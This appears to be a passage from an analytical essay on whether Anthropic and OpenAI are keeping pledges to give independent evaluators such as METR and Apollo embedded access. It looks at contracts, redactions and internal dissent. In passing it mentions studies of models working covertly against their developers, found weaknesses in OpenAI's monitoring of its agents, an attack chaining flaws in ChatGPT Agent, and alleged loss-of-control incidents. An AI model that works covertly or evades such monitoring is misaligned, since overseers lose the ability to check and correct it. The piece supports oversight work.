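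Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. The sources were anonymous and may have wanted to influence the negotiation. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that allowed a company to stop evaluators from publishing confidential information, so the lawyers probably started from terms that contradicted what their chief executives had just said.

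Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a similar account from inside the company. In a statement that Zvi quotes, he recalled seeing auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. One would expect this if nobody had turned the promise into an instruction. Balesni may not be impartial, because OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

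### Traces at Anthropic

Six desks and laptops are a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size, but giving METR the right to publish unwelcome findings could do it considerable harm. METR can defend that right by objecting publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far, without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, binding agreements cover the team, and METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

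An earlier collaboration gives some idea of how Anthropic uses redactions. On 5 November METR published a study of how fast the company's models were improving, based on internal data and interviews. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR thought the public now had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could have helped others go faster.

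The agreement between METR and Anthropic about the extent of the redactions is strong evidence, because METR wanted to show its evidence and Anthropic wanted to withhold it. The decision to publish is harder to interpret. The finding that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slower pace looks embarrassing, so by letting it appear the company seems to have put honesty ahead of its reputation. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may have liked the news.

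McCandlish also wrote that the study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so the study cannot show that Anthropic has kept the pledge. By 5 November, METR's *Updates* listed several reviews of Anthropic's work, but METR did not describe any of them there as the product of its embedded team.

Anthropic's record calls for caution about the prior odds. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website did discuss the change. Anthropic could rewrite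 that promise without anyone else's agreement, as it did with the pledge to pause. It can still end METR's access, but METR would notice and could tell people.

An institution's lobbying is also evidence of whether it will act on what it says. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called in June for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Such a law would prevent a company from dropping outside testing when it became inconvenient. Until Congress passes one, however, Anthropic gives up little by calling for it.

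This suggests that Anthropic has largely kept the access part of its promise. No case has yet tested whether METR can publish something that Anthropic's leaders would rather keep quiet.

### Traces at OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts are real and some of the work is valuable. Apollo will put six people inside the company to investigate, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI has also let outsiders find embarrassing faults. In a three-week exercise included in METR's list for 22 October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

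But these are separate projects with fixed subjects. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the article's tone, but the concession comes from OpenAI itself. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

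ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, since the accord requires only an independent assessment of a company's controls. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. California had also sued OpenAI that week over what the attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. These are allegations, but lawyers for a company facing such a lawsuit would prefer outsiders to see less.

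OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it does not explain why none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

OpenAI's pledge closely resembles the worked example, with a public statement, a funded programme and contrary terms from the people who had to carry it out. By mid-November the company had not done what Altman promised. It seems somewhat less likely than not to do so by mid-2027, because its leaders have publicly defended the narrower terms.

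### Who checks the evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so a company can call almost any arrangement an independent evaluation. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, has tried to make the term more exact by defining four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When a company announces an audit, a reader can ask which level it would meet.

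METR depends less on developers' money than most auditors do. Donors fund it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. But it does depend on developers inviting it back. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They stood by their findings, but an evaluator's mild wording about a company may partly reflect a wish to be invited back.

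Goodfire is less like an auditor than OpenAI's other three assessors. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. That arrangement may well make the models safer, but the public learns little from it about whether OpenAI keeps its word.

### When to look again

Several commitments can already be checked against dates. If Transluce began when it signed, its six weeks run until about the end of December, and Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment with broader access early that year. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

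At the end of March, an observer could check whether METR's embedded team has published anything about Anthropic's practices or incidents, and whether it has objected to a redaction. The observer could also check whether Apollo has reported that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and whether any OpenAI assessor has been given access to Slack or assigned to check the company's commitments. Silence from METR would be ambiguous in March, because careful work takes time, but much less so a year after the pledge.

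### The government's model reviews

The same steps are quicker to apply to the US government's voluntary model reviews. The promise, restated as an act, is that federal testers will examine each leading developer's new closed models for biological and hacking risks. President Trump has formal authority over the policy, White House security officials have much of the real authority, and CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, has the testers.

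OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which predates this year's changes, describes how the unit, then called CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so the account is good evidence that the testers were competent and had useful access. The unit no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders have almost no way to tell how thorough its reviews are. The Super Intelligence Force's report, due early in 2027, is the next chance to find out.

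### Unity and dissent can both mislead

When an institution's members all agree, no unit will refuse to carry out a promise, but their agreement does not make the leaders sincere. Suppose that the leaders of a united company mean a promise with probability 0.5, and that its units would then deliver with probability 0.95. The chance that the company keeps the promise is about 48 per cent. If the leaders of a divided company mean it with probability 0.9, and its units would then deliver with probability 0.6, the chance is 54 per cent. The Soviet leadership and its military agreed about biological weapons, and their unity made it easier to break the treaty banning them.

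It is also a mistake to treat open dissent as a sign that a promise will fail, because the people who complain may be the ones who can stop a launch. OpenAI's safety staff had found fault with GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it, and employees protested before Greg Brockman decided to withhold his second $25 million from a super PAC. The objectors were winning some of these arguments, which an outsider who saw only the dissent would have missed.

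A dissenter has a working veto if she has used it to change a decision and kept her job. By that test, the three dismissed researchers had none. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's tweet an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His criticism shows that people inside OpenAI knew of the pledge and took it literally, but the criticism did not change the contracts.

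### Telling fragmentation from bad faith

A company can break a promise because it is divided or because the promise was insincere, and the best evidence of which is what the speaker knew when making it. Altman's promise was insincere if internal records show that lawyers had already told him they would never accept employee-like access, but careless if he posted his reply within hours of Amodei's essay and nobody had consulted the lawyers. Outsiders seldom see such records, though a lawsuit like California's can reveal them.

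The direction of a company's mistakes helps distinguish poor coordination from self-interest. Units that merely fail to coordinate should sometimes give evaluators too much, for example by leaving them with access that the contract excludes. If every discrepancy favours the company, self-interest is the more likely cause, though lawyers and research managers each have reasons to restrict access without instructions from above.

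Leaders' actions after they learn of the gap are usually easier to observe. A sincere leader who finds that subordinates have narrowed a promise can overrule them, or admit that the promise went too far and explain the change. Anthropic's negotiating position reportedly moved within days in October, and its terms with METR ended up close to what Amodei had said. A fragmented company behaves this way when someone at the top wants the promise kept, although press attention may also have helped.

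Ignorance was a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's terms in October, but a weak one after 16 November, when former employees and outside researchers publicly compared the contracts with Altman's words and the company responded. OpenAI could widen the access for the longer Transluce assessment planned for early 2027. If it does so and asks someone to check its commitments, poor coordination will look like the better explanation for what happened in the autumn. If the terms stay narrow and the company starts to describe them as what Altman promised, bad faith or an unannounced change of mind will be more likely.
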